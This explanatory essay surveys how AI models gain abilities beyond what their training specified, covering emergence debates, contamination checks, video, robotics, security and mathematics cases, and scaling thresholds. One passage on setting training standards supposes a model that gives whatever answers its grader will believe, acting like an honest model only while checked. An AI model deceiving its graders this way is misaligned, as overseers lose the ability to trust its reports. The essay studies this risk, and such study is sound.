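# AI abilities that go beyond training: what explains them and whether they can improve training

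## What it means for an ability to exceed training

An ability exceeds training when a model can do something that its data, labels or objective did not directly specify. For example, a model trained to imitate people's chess games may play better than those people, and a model may translate French although its developers removed French web pages from its training data. A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Engineers choose a learning procedure and supply text, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its output scores well. The engineers then have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

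### What each stage of training specifies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote, divides the training of a model into pre-training and post-training. Pre-training is the stage that takes the most data and computing power. The model works through billions or trillions of examples and learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that this stage maximises, averaged over all the texts in the collection:

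$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters. In the text "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.6 scores about −0.5 at that position, and a model that gave it 0.01 scores about −4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the score at each token in the collection. The "loss" that engineers try to reduce is this score with its sign reversed. So the developers specify the training text and the goal of giving it a high probability, but the formula has no separate term for grammar, geography or arithmetic. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet reliably follow instructions.

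Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning on examples. Developers score the model the same way as in pretraining, but replace the web data with a much smaller set of requests paired with good responses, which serve as the labels. *Controllable AI* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, describes this stage as bringing out and formatting what the base model can already do, more than teaching it anything new.

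In reinforcement learning the developers supply no response to copy. The model writes its own output $x$, a judge or a program returns a number $R(x)$, and training raises the average of that number:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)]$$

The reward may reflect what human raters prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training with automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A reward carries far less detail than a label. For an algebra problem, the label could be a worked solution that specifies every line, while a reward of 1 for the right final answer doesn't specify any of the steps that lead to it.

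People do not specify how the network should get its results at any of these stages. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that programmers choose the general algorithm for learning from data and discover the model's specific abilities afterwards. Some gap between what training specifies and what a model can do is therefore normal. The interesting cases are those with a wide gap, which can arise in several ways.

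### Four ways to exceed training

A model can outperform each of the people it imitates. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained on records of chess games sometimes outperformed every player in them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model imitates a group rather than one person, and groups often do better than any one member. For example, if a student copies a quiz from thirty classmates who each miss different questions, and always writes down the most common answer, the copy can score higher than the best classmate's quiz. The model exceeds the skill of each individual source, though the data as a whole may well contain the right answer.

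It is harder to explain how a model can outperform a single supervisor, because there are no other labelers to outvote the supervisor's errors. Suppose a manager with poor French trains a fluent clerk to sort letters written in French into complaints and thank-you notes, but puts a fair number of the examples in the wrong pile. The clerk works out what the piles are for and sorts better than the manager. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at the AI company OpenAI fine-tuned strong models on labels from much weaker ones, and the strong models consistently outperformed their supervisors. The researchers' explanation is that the strong models, like the clerk, already had the skill, and the labels only needed to indicate which skill to use.

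Some models solve tasks harder than any they were trained on, or combine things they learned in a new way. Similarly, a child who has practised adding two-digit numbers can add five-digit numbers by carrying in the same way. Someone who hears from one friend that Ana works at the library, and from another that the library closes on Mondays, knows not to look for her there on a Monday. Abreu and colleagues tested whether models can combine facts like this. They simulated experts who each knew part of a set of linked facts, trained a model on what the experts wrote, and then asked it questions that needed one fact from each of two experts, so no single expert could have answered them. They reason that a model can answer such questions if combining facts is a simpler solution for it than memorising every answer.

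Lastly, a model can gain an ability that its developers did not intend to teach it, much as people who read crime novels for the plot pick up a fair amount of police procedure over the years. One example is the French translation mentioned above, which comes from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. A recent example is the computer-security skill of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which grew out of general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

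These can overlap. For instance, the question about Ana is a new combination, and neither friend could answer it alone. Specifying what an ability exceeds matters more, since a model can go well beyond its labels while staying within its data.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Researchers often call all such abilities "emergent", but they use the word in two senses. In the broad sense, an ability is emergent if nobody built it in. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) defines emergence as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) list studies that call numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning emergent because no one explicitly trained the models for them. The problem with this sense is that it excludes almost nothing. CSET accepts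 this and counts every ability of a neural network as emergent.

In the narrow sense, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed this definition in 2022, and three-digit addition is the usual example. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) find in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that this definition is the most used in academic work. Researchers dispute how suddenly these abilities appear as models grow.

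Exceeding training is different from being emergent in the narrow sense, and an ability can do either without the other. If developers filled the training data with sums and only their largest model learned to add, addition would be emergent but would not exceed training, because training specified it thoroughly. If models of every size picked up some translation from stray phrases in their data, and larger models were somewhat better at it, translation would exceed training without being emergent. GPT-2 only partly fits this second pattern. Radford and colleagues did not explicitly train it on the tasks they tested, and its performance across them improved gradually with size. But they report that in question answering and translation, a model had to reach a certain size before it beat even trivial methods.

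Krakauer and colleagues would restrict the word "emergent" further. In physics, they note, a property emerges when a new and simpler description becomes good enough for prediction. Engineers, for example, can describe the flow of water without following its molecules. Krakauer and colleagues want comparable evidence from inside the network before anyone calls an ability emergent. Berti and colleagues adopt that test and report that researchers have not yet applied it to most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued.

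### Why "not specified" is a matter of degree

GPT-2's ability to translate French into English is not a clean example of a model doing something without examples in its data, because its training text contained demonstrations of translation that nobody had included for that purpose. The model scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches human ones. That was poor even then (the best system that had learned without paired translations reached 33.5), but it surprised Radford and colleagues, who had deliberately removed non-English pages. When they searched the remaining text, they found about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes, or 0.025%. Some of it came from English writers who quoted a French phrase and then explained it.

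In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Briakou, Cherry and Foster examined where Google's language model PaLM got its ability to translate. They found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences in its training data, covering all 44 of the languages they paired with English, although only 0.34% of the training passages contained such a pair. They then trained small versions of PaLM without the pairs they had found. In a model with 1 billion parameters, translation into English from widely used languages dropped by 7.4 BLEU points. In a model with 8 billion, the losses were about 2 or 3 points. So translations that happened to be in the training data explain part of the ability, and a smaller part in the larger model. The explanation for the rest is less clear. The larger model may piece translation together from separate texts in each language, or it may rely on examples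 the search missed, since the search could not detect anything shorter than a sentence. Briakou and colleagues did not repeat the removal on the full PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters.

Much of a model's training data probably has this half-taught character. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) observes that a textbook passage may contain definitions and worked examples without setting the reader a problem. Burns and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own result, that beating a weak supervisor's labels may have been artificially easy because their strong models had already read a great deal of competent human writing in pre-training. In the terms used above, those models exceeded their labels but may not have exceeded their data.

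The objective is even harder to pin down than the data. Radford and colleagues speculated that a capable enough model would learn to perform the tasks it sees in text, because doing so helps it predict what comes next. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky extends this argument in the essay *GPTs are predictors not imitators*. Suppose a web page lists products of two large prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The page's author only had to multiply the primes, but a model has to factor each product to predict them, which is far harder. Other pages report the results of experiments, and predicting those well would require working out how the experiments turned out. Predicting human text can therefore demand more skill than writing it, so the task does not limit a model to human-level ability.

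One reader replied beneath the essay that we can learn little from this about any actual model. People would profit from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but nobody concludes that they can. Yudkowsky answered that he only meant to refute the idea that imitation stops at human level, and the two agree on that point. The reply still seems right that the argument doesn't show what an actual model can do. Training favours skills that would improve prediction, if the model can find them, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

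The objective of text prediction could be said to "specify" every skill that ever left a trace in writing, in which case nothing can exceed it, or only the exact sentences in the data, in which case a model exceeds it whenever it produces a new one. Neither reading is very useful, so the definition includes the word "directly". For the same reason, anyone claiming that an ability exceeds training should report how close the data came to the task and how much of the ability remains when the closest examples are removed.

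Outsiders cannot give that account for most leading models. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) states that without the pre-training data, it is impossible to measure how far a new test lies outside it. Researchers can avoid this problem by making the data themselves. Abreu and colleagues gave the people and places in their web of facts invented names, so that their model could not have encountered the facts before. *Beyond the Training Distribution* does something similar with models that write small programs, and finds that more varied training examples raised success on unfamiliar problems from about 10% to about 19%. Controlling the data this way means using small models and small artificial worlds, so the findings may not apply to large models trained on the web.

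### The training standard

Every stage of training needs some way to determine which outputs to reinforce, such as a label, a reward, a list of grading criteria or a test that a program must pass. Together these make up the training standard. People have mostly supplied it by choosing the text, writing the example responses, rating the outputs or setting the tests.

This arrangement is harder to sustain when a model's abilities exceed its training. Burns and colleagues imagine a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human rater could reliably judge whether the code is safe, or even whether it does what the user asked. If the model can judge such work better than its raters, an obvious remedy is to let it supply some of the labels or rewards for the next round of training.

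Whether it is wise to train on a model's labels depends first on how the model came to outperform its sources. If it does so only because their separate mistakes cancel out, it will still repeat any mistake that most of them share. Abreu and colleagues note that people outside a subject often do share misconceptions about it. Labels from such a model would correct the scattered errors but entrench the common ones. A model that surpassed its sources by using a proof checker would not have this weakness.

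The other question is whether the surplus can safely become part of the standard, even when the ability is real. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains why good results in training do not settle this: two different goals can produce identical behaviour during training and different behaviour afterwards. For example, one model might give true answers while another gives whatever answers its grader will believe. As long as the grader catches every error, both earn the same reward. They diverge on the questions the grader cannot check, which are the ones where people would most want a model's help in setting the standard.

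## Abilities that no one targeted: the main cases and how strong they are

Language models pick up tasks from a few examples in a prompt. Video generators solve mazes, and robots fold shirts with arms that were not used for folding in training. One general-purpose model turned out to be very good at finding security flaws, and in November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. These abilities appear to exceed different parts of training, so for each case it helps to ask whether the task was in the data, whether the objective rewarded it, and what comparison rules out a more ordinary explanation.

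### How test questions in the training data can fake an ability

The first explanation to check is contamination, which means that the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. A student who has already found the exam and its answers online can get full marks without understanding the subject. This risk is constant for models trained on much of the public web, because people publish tests, solutions and discussions of both.

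The most direct check is to look for the test material in the training data and retrain without it, as Briakou and colleagues did with translated sentences. But retraining is expensive, and few outsiders have the data. It is cheaper to invent a task that nobody has published, or to ask questions whose answers nobody knew when the developers collected the data. Researchers can also train two models that differ only in whether they saw the material.

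A new test question rules out a memorised answer, but the model may still have had long practice at questions of the same kind. Someone who has done a thousand sudokus can solve tomorrow's, which is new to them, but we wouldn't say that this goes beyond their practice. So it matters whether the kind of task is new or only the particular question.

### Learning a task from the prompt

In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed at scale that a language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. For example, given "hot, cold; early, late; heavy," the model continues with "light". *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the third in a series of steps: GPT-1 needed fine-tuning for each task, GPT-2 could attempt some tasks without it, and GPT-3 could learn from examples in the prompt.

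Nobody trained GPT-3 specifically to learn from prompts, but training it to predict text rewarded the skill indirectly, because the web contains many glossaries, quizzes and tables in which each line repeats a pattern.

If a model can already produce opposites, the examples only need to show that opposites are wanted. Researchers call this task recognition, and they distinguish it from task learning, in which the model works out an unfamiliar rule from the examples. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that either could explain why scores improve with more examples, so further controls are needed to tell them apart. An invented rule helps because the model cannot simply recognise it, and Hochlehnert and colleagues built one for a newer kind of model.

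### Video generators that solve mazes

Developers train video generators to produce plausible footage, not to solve puzzles. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a still picture and a written instruction, and had it generate an eight-second video. For a maze, the instruction was to slide a red circle along the white path to a green one. A program then checked whether the red circle had crossed a wall.

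Veo 3 solved 78% of 5×5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. This measure is generous, because one success in ten attempts is enough and someone has to pick it out. If every maze were equally hard and every attempt independent, a model that succeeded on one attempt in seven would solve about 79% of mazes within ten attempts, since $1-(6/7)^{10} \approx 0.79$. The result therefore shows that Veo 3 can solve most small mazes, but not that it does so reliably.

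Veo 3's other scores were uneven. When it had to complete a pattern symmetrically, its scores with the best and worst prompt wordings differed by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns. In visual analogies it could handle a change of colour or size, but it scored below chance on rotations and reflections. It also detected edges in photographs less well than a specialised program (0.77 against 0.90 on the standard measure). Wiedemer and colleagues compare this to GPT-3, which fell well below fine-tuned models on many tasks. They regard their scores as a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, because a better prompt might raise them. That is a reasonable way to judge whether an ability exists, but it doesn't help a user who has to guess the right prompt.

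A language model, rather than the video model, could have solved the puzzles. Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each prompt, and the rewritten prompt could contain the solution. To test this, Wiedemer and colleagues gave the pictures to a language model alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task. They concede that the sudoku solutions probably did come from the language model.

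Contamination is harder to dismiss, because their main text reports no search of Veo's training data and people do post animations of mazes being solved. There is a small hint that familiar footage matters in the test of picking out objects in a picture. Veo 3 scored 0.74 when asked for a green background and 0.66 when asked for a white one, possibly because so much footage uses green screens. *Thinking in Frames* (2026) interprets success at maze navigation as going beyond "simple pixel-level memorization". That may well be right, but the test rules out only the replay of stored mazes. A model that had watched thousands of other mazes being solved would also pass. Researchers now treat the ability itself as established. For example, *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) uses more than 480 mazes and two other video generators to study when, during generation, a model settles on its route.

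Hochlehnert and colleagues dealt with contamination by inventing a task, which they call Chromatic scramble. A digital picture stores each point as amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255, and the task is to change every point by this rule:

$$r_{\text{new}} = 255 - b, \qquad g_{\text{new}} = g, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = (r + 128) \bmod 256$$

A pure red point (255, 0, 0) becomes (255, 0, 127), a strong pink. The prompt always described the rule in words, but with no examples, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 did about as badly as if it had left the picture unchanged. Hochlehnert and colleagues then tried 32 ways of laying out examples for still pictures. A single example reduced the error in 31 of them, and four examples beat one in 28.

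But Omni probably did not infer the rule from that single example. A scrambled picture without the original helped nearly as much as a before-and-after pair, although nobody could infer the rule from the scrambled picture alone. The picture seems to have shown Omni what kind of result to produce, which is closer to task recognition than to learning. The further gains from four examples look more like learning, but they aren't conclusive. In some layouts, examples made the results worse, usually because Omni mixed elements of several examples into its answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues expect examples to work within what pre-training covered, not to give a model entirely new abilities.

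### Robots that recombine skills

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trains models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The models learn mostly by imitating recorded movements, so the strength of these cases depends on how far the robot goes beyond its recordings.

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on recordings of robots putting eggs into cartons and videos of people sorting eggs by colour. Only the human videos showed the sorting. The people wore cameras on their heads, software tracked their hands, and the model learned to predict the hand movements as if a person were one more type of robot. A model trained only on robot recordings put the eggs in cartons at random and got 57% right. Adding the human videos raised this to 78%, and raised the score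 for tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home from 32% to 71%.

The comparison in this study is unusually good because Kareer and colleagues tested six levels of pre-training, each more varied than the last, and at every level trained one model with the human videos and one on robot data alone. The videos didn't help at the two lowest levels but helped a great deal at the highest. Without them, the model was about equally bad at sorting eggs at every level. So more varied pre-training did not by itself teach the model to sort eggs, but it allowed the model to learn sorting from videos of people.

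Egg sorting was still in the data, because people demonstrated it on video. The model went beyond what its robot recordings showed. Nobody told it how hand movements correspond to robot movements, apart from putting both into a similar format.

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) went further with a later model. It folded shirts with a large two-armed industrial robot, though they had never recorded that robot folding laundry. Most of their folding data came from a smaller, lighter robot. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten of their most experienced human operators, who had also never folded shirts with the large robot, succeeded in 80.6% by remote control. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms better, rather than just copying the tilted approach that people often use when operating the small robot.

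This comparison makes the 80% meaningful because it shows how hard it is for a skilled person to switch between robots. Only the pairing of shirt folding with this robot was new to the model. Its data included plenty of folding, and the robot was also familiar.

Ai and colleagues also tried tasks for which they had collected no recordings, such as scooping rice into a cooker. Performance on such tasks fell substantially when they removed the 20% of the data with the most varied tasks, but much less when they removed a random 20%. The variety of the data therefore mattered more than its volume, as we would expect if the model was assembling new tasks from pieces of old ones.

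In the announcement that accompanied its paper *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence describes one such task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. On its own, the robot managed part of the task after a few false starts, and it did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company searched at length for the source of this ability and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related material in a public dataset. It thinks general knowledge from the web also contributed.

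Without that search, "no training data for this task" would have sounded stronger than it was. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is so large that they often cannot tell whether a task is truly unseen, and that the model may mostly be "remixing" skills from elsewhere. They reply that this is what generalising by combination means, and that a user who wants the potato cooked won't care. I think that is right in practice, but the distinction affects what to expect next, because a robot that works by recombining skills needs those skills to be somewhere in its data.

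### Security skill in a general-purpose model

Anthropic's own researchers describe Claude Mythos Preview's security skill as a by-product of general training. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have this skill. In one test on flaws in the Firefox browser, the previous model, Opus 4.6, produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

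Much of the skill is close to what the objective rewarded. A programmer who can find and repair a subtle fault already knows most of what an attacker needs to know, and Carlini and colleagues report that the same general improvements made the model better at both repair and attack. The word "explicitly" is also compatible with training that included some security exercises among a great many coding tasks. The statement is about Mythos Preview and may not hold for later Mythos models.

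Carlini and colleagues point out that a test based on known flaws cannot easily distinguish skill from memory, so they directed Mythos Preview to look for flaws that nobody had reported, which it could not have memorized. It found such flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The findings were also real. Software tools can confirm flaws of the main type they looked for, and security contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

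This is strong evidence that the individual discoveries were new. But the training data surely included general methods for finding software flaws, since people have written about such flaws for decades, and a new flaw can be of a known type.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was a step up in security, a field where models were already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen security benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in turning known flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's technical report describes large gains on many kinds of test at once, which fits the explanation that the security skills came from general improvement. A jump in security alone would have made undisclosed targeted training a more likely explanation. Training the same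 model without security material and measuring how much of the skill remained would be a stronger test.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found a proof while working with Claude. The proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he released it as millions of lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

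This case rules out a memorised answer most firmly, because mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 150 years without finding one. A security flaw, by contrast, may survive for 27 years partly because few people looked at that part of the program.

Claude's data would have included much of what mathematicians had written about the problem, along with techniques from neighbouring fields. Developers do train models on mathematics deliberately, often through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The proof therefore goes beyond the data because its result is new, but it goes beyond the training objective only in its difficulty.

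The remaining dull explanation is that Alpöge had the ideas and Claude did the labour. The computer check shows whether each step is correct, but not who contributed it. Alpöge, quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, says he guided the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof is therefore good evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together, but weaker evidence of what the model would do alone.

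Anthropic reports that in an earlier attempt, Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but, after some encouraging prompts, produced a different new result, an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Nobody had asked for that theorem, but developers deliberately train models in its field.

### Beyond the data or beyond the objective

| Case | Was it in the data? | Was it in the objective? | Most useful comparison |
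|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from the prompt | Many lists and patterns of the same form | Indirectly, because it helps prediction | An invented rule, with and without examples |
| Mazes in video | Unknown, and quite possibly | No | A language model alone on the same pictures |
| Scrambled colours in video | The rule, almost certainly not | No | The same written rule with no examples |
| Sorting eggs | Yes, in videos of people | Yes, as movements to imitate | The same model without the human videos |
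| Folding shirts on a new robot | Yes, but on other robots | Yes, as movements to imitate | Skilled people facing the same switch |
| Finding security flaws | The craft yes, the new flaws no | Closely related coding skills | Flaws that nobody had reported |
| Riemann hypothesis | The background yes, the proof no | Mathematics in general | A problem that nobody had solved |

The security flaws and the proof go well beyond the training data, but they are in or close to subjects that developers trained models on intensively. The mazes go beyond the training objective, though perhaps not beyond the data. Only the scrambled colours are a good candidate for going beyond both. Even there, the model failed when it had only the written rule, and it needed a picture to make progress.

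So the most impressive of these abilities are also the closest to what developers deliberately trained. With so few cases this could be a coincidence, but the robots and the security model do seem to have gained their skills by extending or recombining what they had practised. The pattern also suggests where developers might look for unintended abilities. For example, a company that trains a model to repair software should expect it to get better at breaking software too, and should test for that before release.

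## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

Developers can test for an unintended ability before release more easily if they know roughly when to expect it. Many abilities improve steadily as models grow, so developers can measure them in small models and extrapolate to larger ones. Others seem absent from small models and then appear in a large one. Berti and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 1% of three-digit additions, one with 13 billion solved 8%, and one with 175 billion solved 80%.

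Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, catalogued abilities that are emergent in this second, narrow sense. Scores typically stay close to chance until models reach a certain size and then rise well above chance, so extrapolating from smaller models would miss the change. One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the main version of this test even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the network's design was to blame. But Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design, beat chance once it reached 540 billion parameters.

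Wei and colleagues claim that these abilities appear abruptly and that nobody could have predicted this from smaller models. Both claims are disputed.

### How the choice of metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is 10 tokens long, and the test gives credit only if all 10 are right. This rule is called exact match. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$:

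| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 10 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.86 | 0.22 | 1.4 |
| 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.8 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

The model's per-token accuracy rises by six percentage points from each row to the next, but its exact-match score rises by 11 points, then 21, then 38. The number of wrong tokens falls by a constant amount from row to row. The apparent jump in exact-match score is sharper for longer answers.

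The same arithmetic makes the rise in addition scores look less abrupt. If each answer had three digits, and the models got each digit right or wrong independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. The climb is fairly steady, given that the second model was about twice the size of the first and the third was about thirteen times the size of the second.

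Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored each answer by how many tokens would have to change to correct it, performance improved much more smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions to detect rare successes, and found that small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic scored above chance. In image networks, they deliberately produced abilities that seemed to appear suddenly.

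Berti and colleagues are not fully persuaded. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000, so counting tokens may be a poor measure of whether it can add. They also point out that some of the smooth curves use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks gradual. Both points are fair, but they weaken the claim that the jumps aren't sharp more than the claim that they are predictable. Someone who needs correct answers will notice when accuracy rises from 11% to 82%, but a developer who had tracked the accuracy of single tokens could still have predicted the improvement.

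Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. On six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that even among small models, the probability given to the correct answer rose with size while scores stayed flat. But they also noted that the lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, because they also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where the answer can be a single letter.

### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

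*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pre-training loss instead of their size. A small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a larger one trained briefly. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them twelve tests. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

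On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU and C-Eval, collections of exam questions in English and Chinese respectively, and a set of school mathematics problems in each language. Every model scored at chance on these four until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about $e^{-2.2} \approx 0.11$.

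To check whether the scoring had created the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics. The first, the probability that the model gave to the right option, showed the same threshold. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all four options, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but the improvement was misleading. A model that puts 0.7 on one option at random and 0.1 on each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it learns to give every option 0.25, its score improves to 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the right answer. Du and colleagues found that no model did better than 0.75 until its loss reached the threshold.

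This is good evidence that the choice of metric does not explain every jump, but it covers only the exam questions. Du and colleagues scored the mathematics problems by exact match alone, so the choice of metric could still explain a jump there.

Berti and colleagues describe one possible reason for such thresholds, from a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues. A model has limited capacity, and training allocates it to whatever reduces the loss most. When Gu and colleagues mixed a small share of invented biographies into web text, models below a certain size learned almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above that size, using capacity on the biographies reduced the loss enough that models began to learn them. The jump also appeared in the loss on unseen text, which is a continuous measure.

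The link between loss and ability does not always hold, though. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models that predict text equally well generally have the same abilities, but Berti and colleagues describe a clear exception. Elhady and colleagues (2025) took a mostly English model and trained one copy on Basque alone and another on Basque with 20% English. Both copies ended up almost equally good at predicting Basque text. But the copy that kept some English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar jump. Berti and colleagues think this contradicts Du and colleagues, who had limited their claim to models trained on the same data. Still, the result means that a developer who changes the data cannot rely on the old loss threshold.

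### Identical models that turn out differently

Scaling curves usually show one training run at each model size, so some jumps could be due to luck. Every run depends on a random seed, a number that determines the model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models that differed only in their seeds.

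In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

For example, suppose 30% of models succeed at one size and 70% at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has about an even chance ($0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$) of seeing a failure followed by a success, and might conclude that the larger size is a threshold. Another developer could do the same and find the jump at a different size.

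Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and output layer of an existing model, Qwen2.5, to random values. They then trained 80 copies on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, copies of the version with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other at least 25%. Copies of the version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25% or higher. The split in the smaller model also appeared in its loss on the questions and was statistically significant ($p < 0.001$).

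Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the copies near 0% had failed to answer in the required format. The groups therefore differed mainly in whether a model had learned to choose an option, and much less in whether it knew the subject. The experiment shows that sudden success can depend on the seed even under a continuous metric, but not that knowledge or reasoning in a leading model would split the same way.

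Some thresholds are real limits on what a model of a given size can learn. In the addition experiment, models with only one layer never managed longer sums, however wide they were. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. But Zhao and colleagues found that the minimum size for success was well below the size at which most of their models succeeded. A large jump at 100 billion parameters therefore doesn't prove that smaller models could not have learned the skill.

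Averaging over many models would hide jumps that happen at different model sizes in different runs. This may explain why Sun and Wang (2025), in a study described by Berti and colleagues, found no sharp transition on any of twelve tests when they analysed thousands of models on public leaderboards.

### Whether examples in the prompt explain the jumps

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) propose in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* that large models have become better at learning from examples in the prompt, rather than gaining many separate skills, and that memory and knowledge of language account for the rest of their improvement. Researchers often include a few solved examples when they test a model, so a test of logic may partly measure how well the model learns a task from those examples.

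Lu and colleagues tested this proposal by giving four families of models, including GPT-3 and LLaMA, 22 tasks without examples. The models did only slightly better than guessing and showed no sudden abilities, except on two tasks. Both exceptions fit the proposal, because one tested facts about Hinduism, which requires memory, and the other tested grammar with nonsense words, which requires knowledge of language.

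The Basque experiment also supports this. The copy trained on Basque alone lost nearly all its ability to learn from prompts within 2,000 steps, although it kept getting better at Basque. When Elhady and colleagues protected that ability in other ways, without mixing English with the Basque throughout training, the gains on the multiple-choice tests returned.

But learning from examples probably can't explain the thresholds that Du and colleagues found. They put examples in the prompts for both MMLU and a reading-comprehension test in a similar format, yet MMLU scores stayed flat until the loss fell to 2.2, while reading-comprehension scores improved from the start. They think this is because MMLU's questions are harder.

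Berti and colleagues object that newer models have made the result out of date, citing, for example, OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. Developers gave the newer models extra training in reasoning, so this doesn't refute what Lu and colleagues found in older models, but it does limit how widely the proposal applies. Claude Mythos Preview could not have recalled the security flaws it found from memory, because they were unreported, and if "learning from the prompt" includes any reasoning about a problem in the prompt, the proposal no longer explains much.

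In *LLMs* (2024), TU Darmstadt's announcement of the study, the researchers conclude that people can control very well how these models learn after all. That seems too strong, because developers did not directly specify the ability to learn from a prompt either, and a model that needs three examples before it can do something harmful can still do it.

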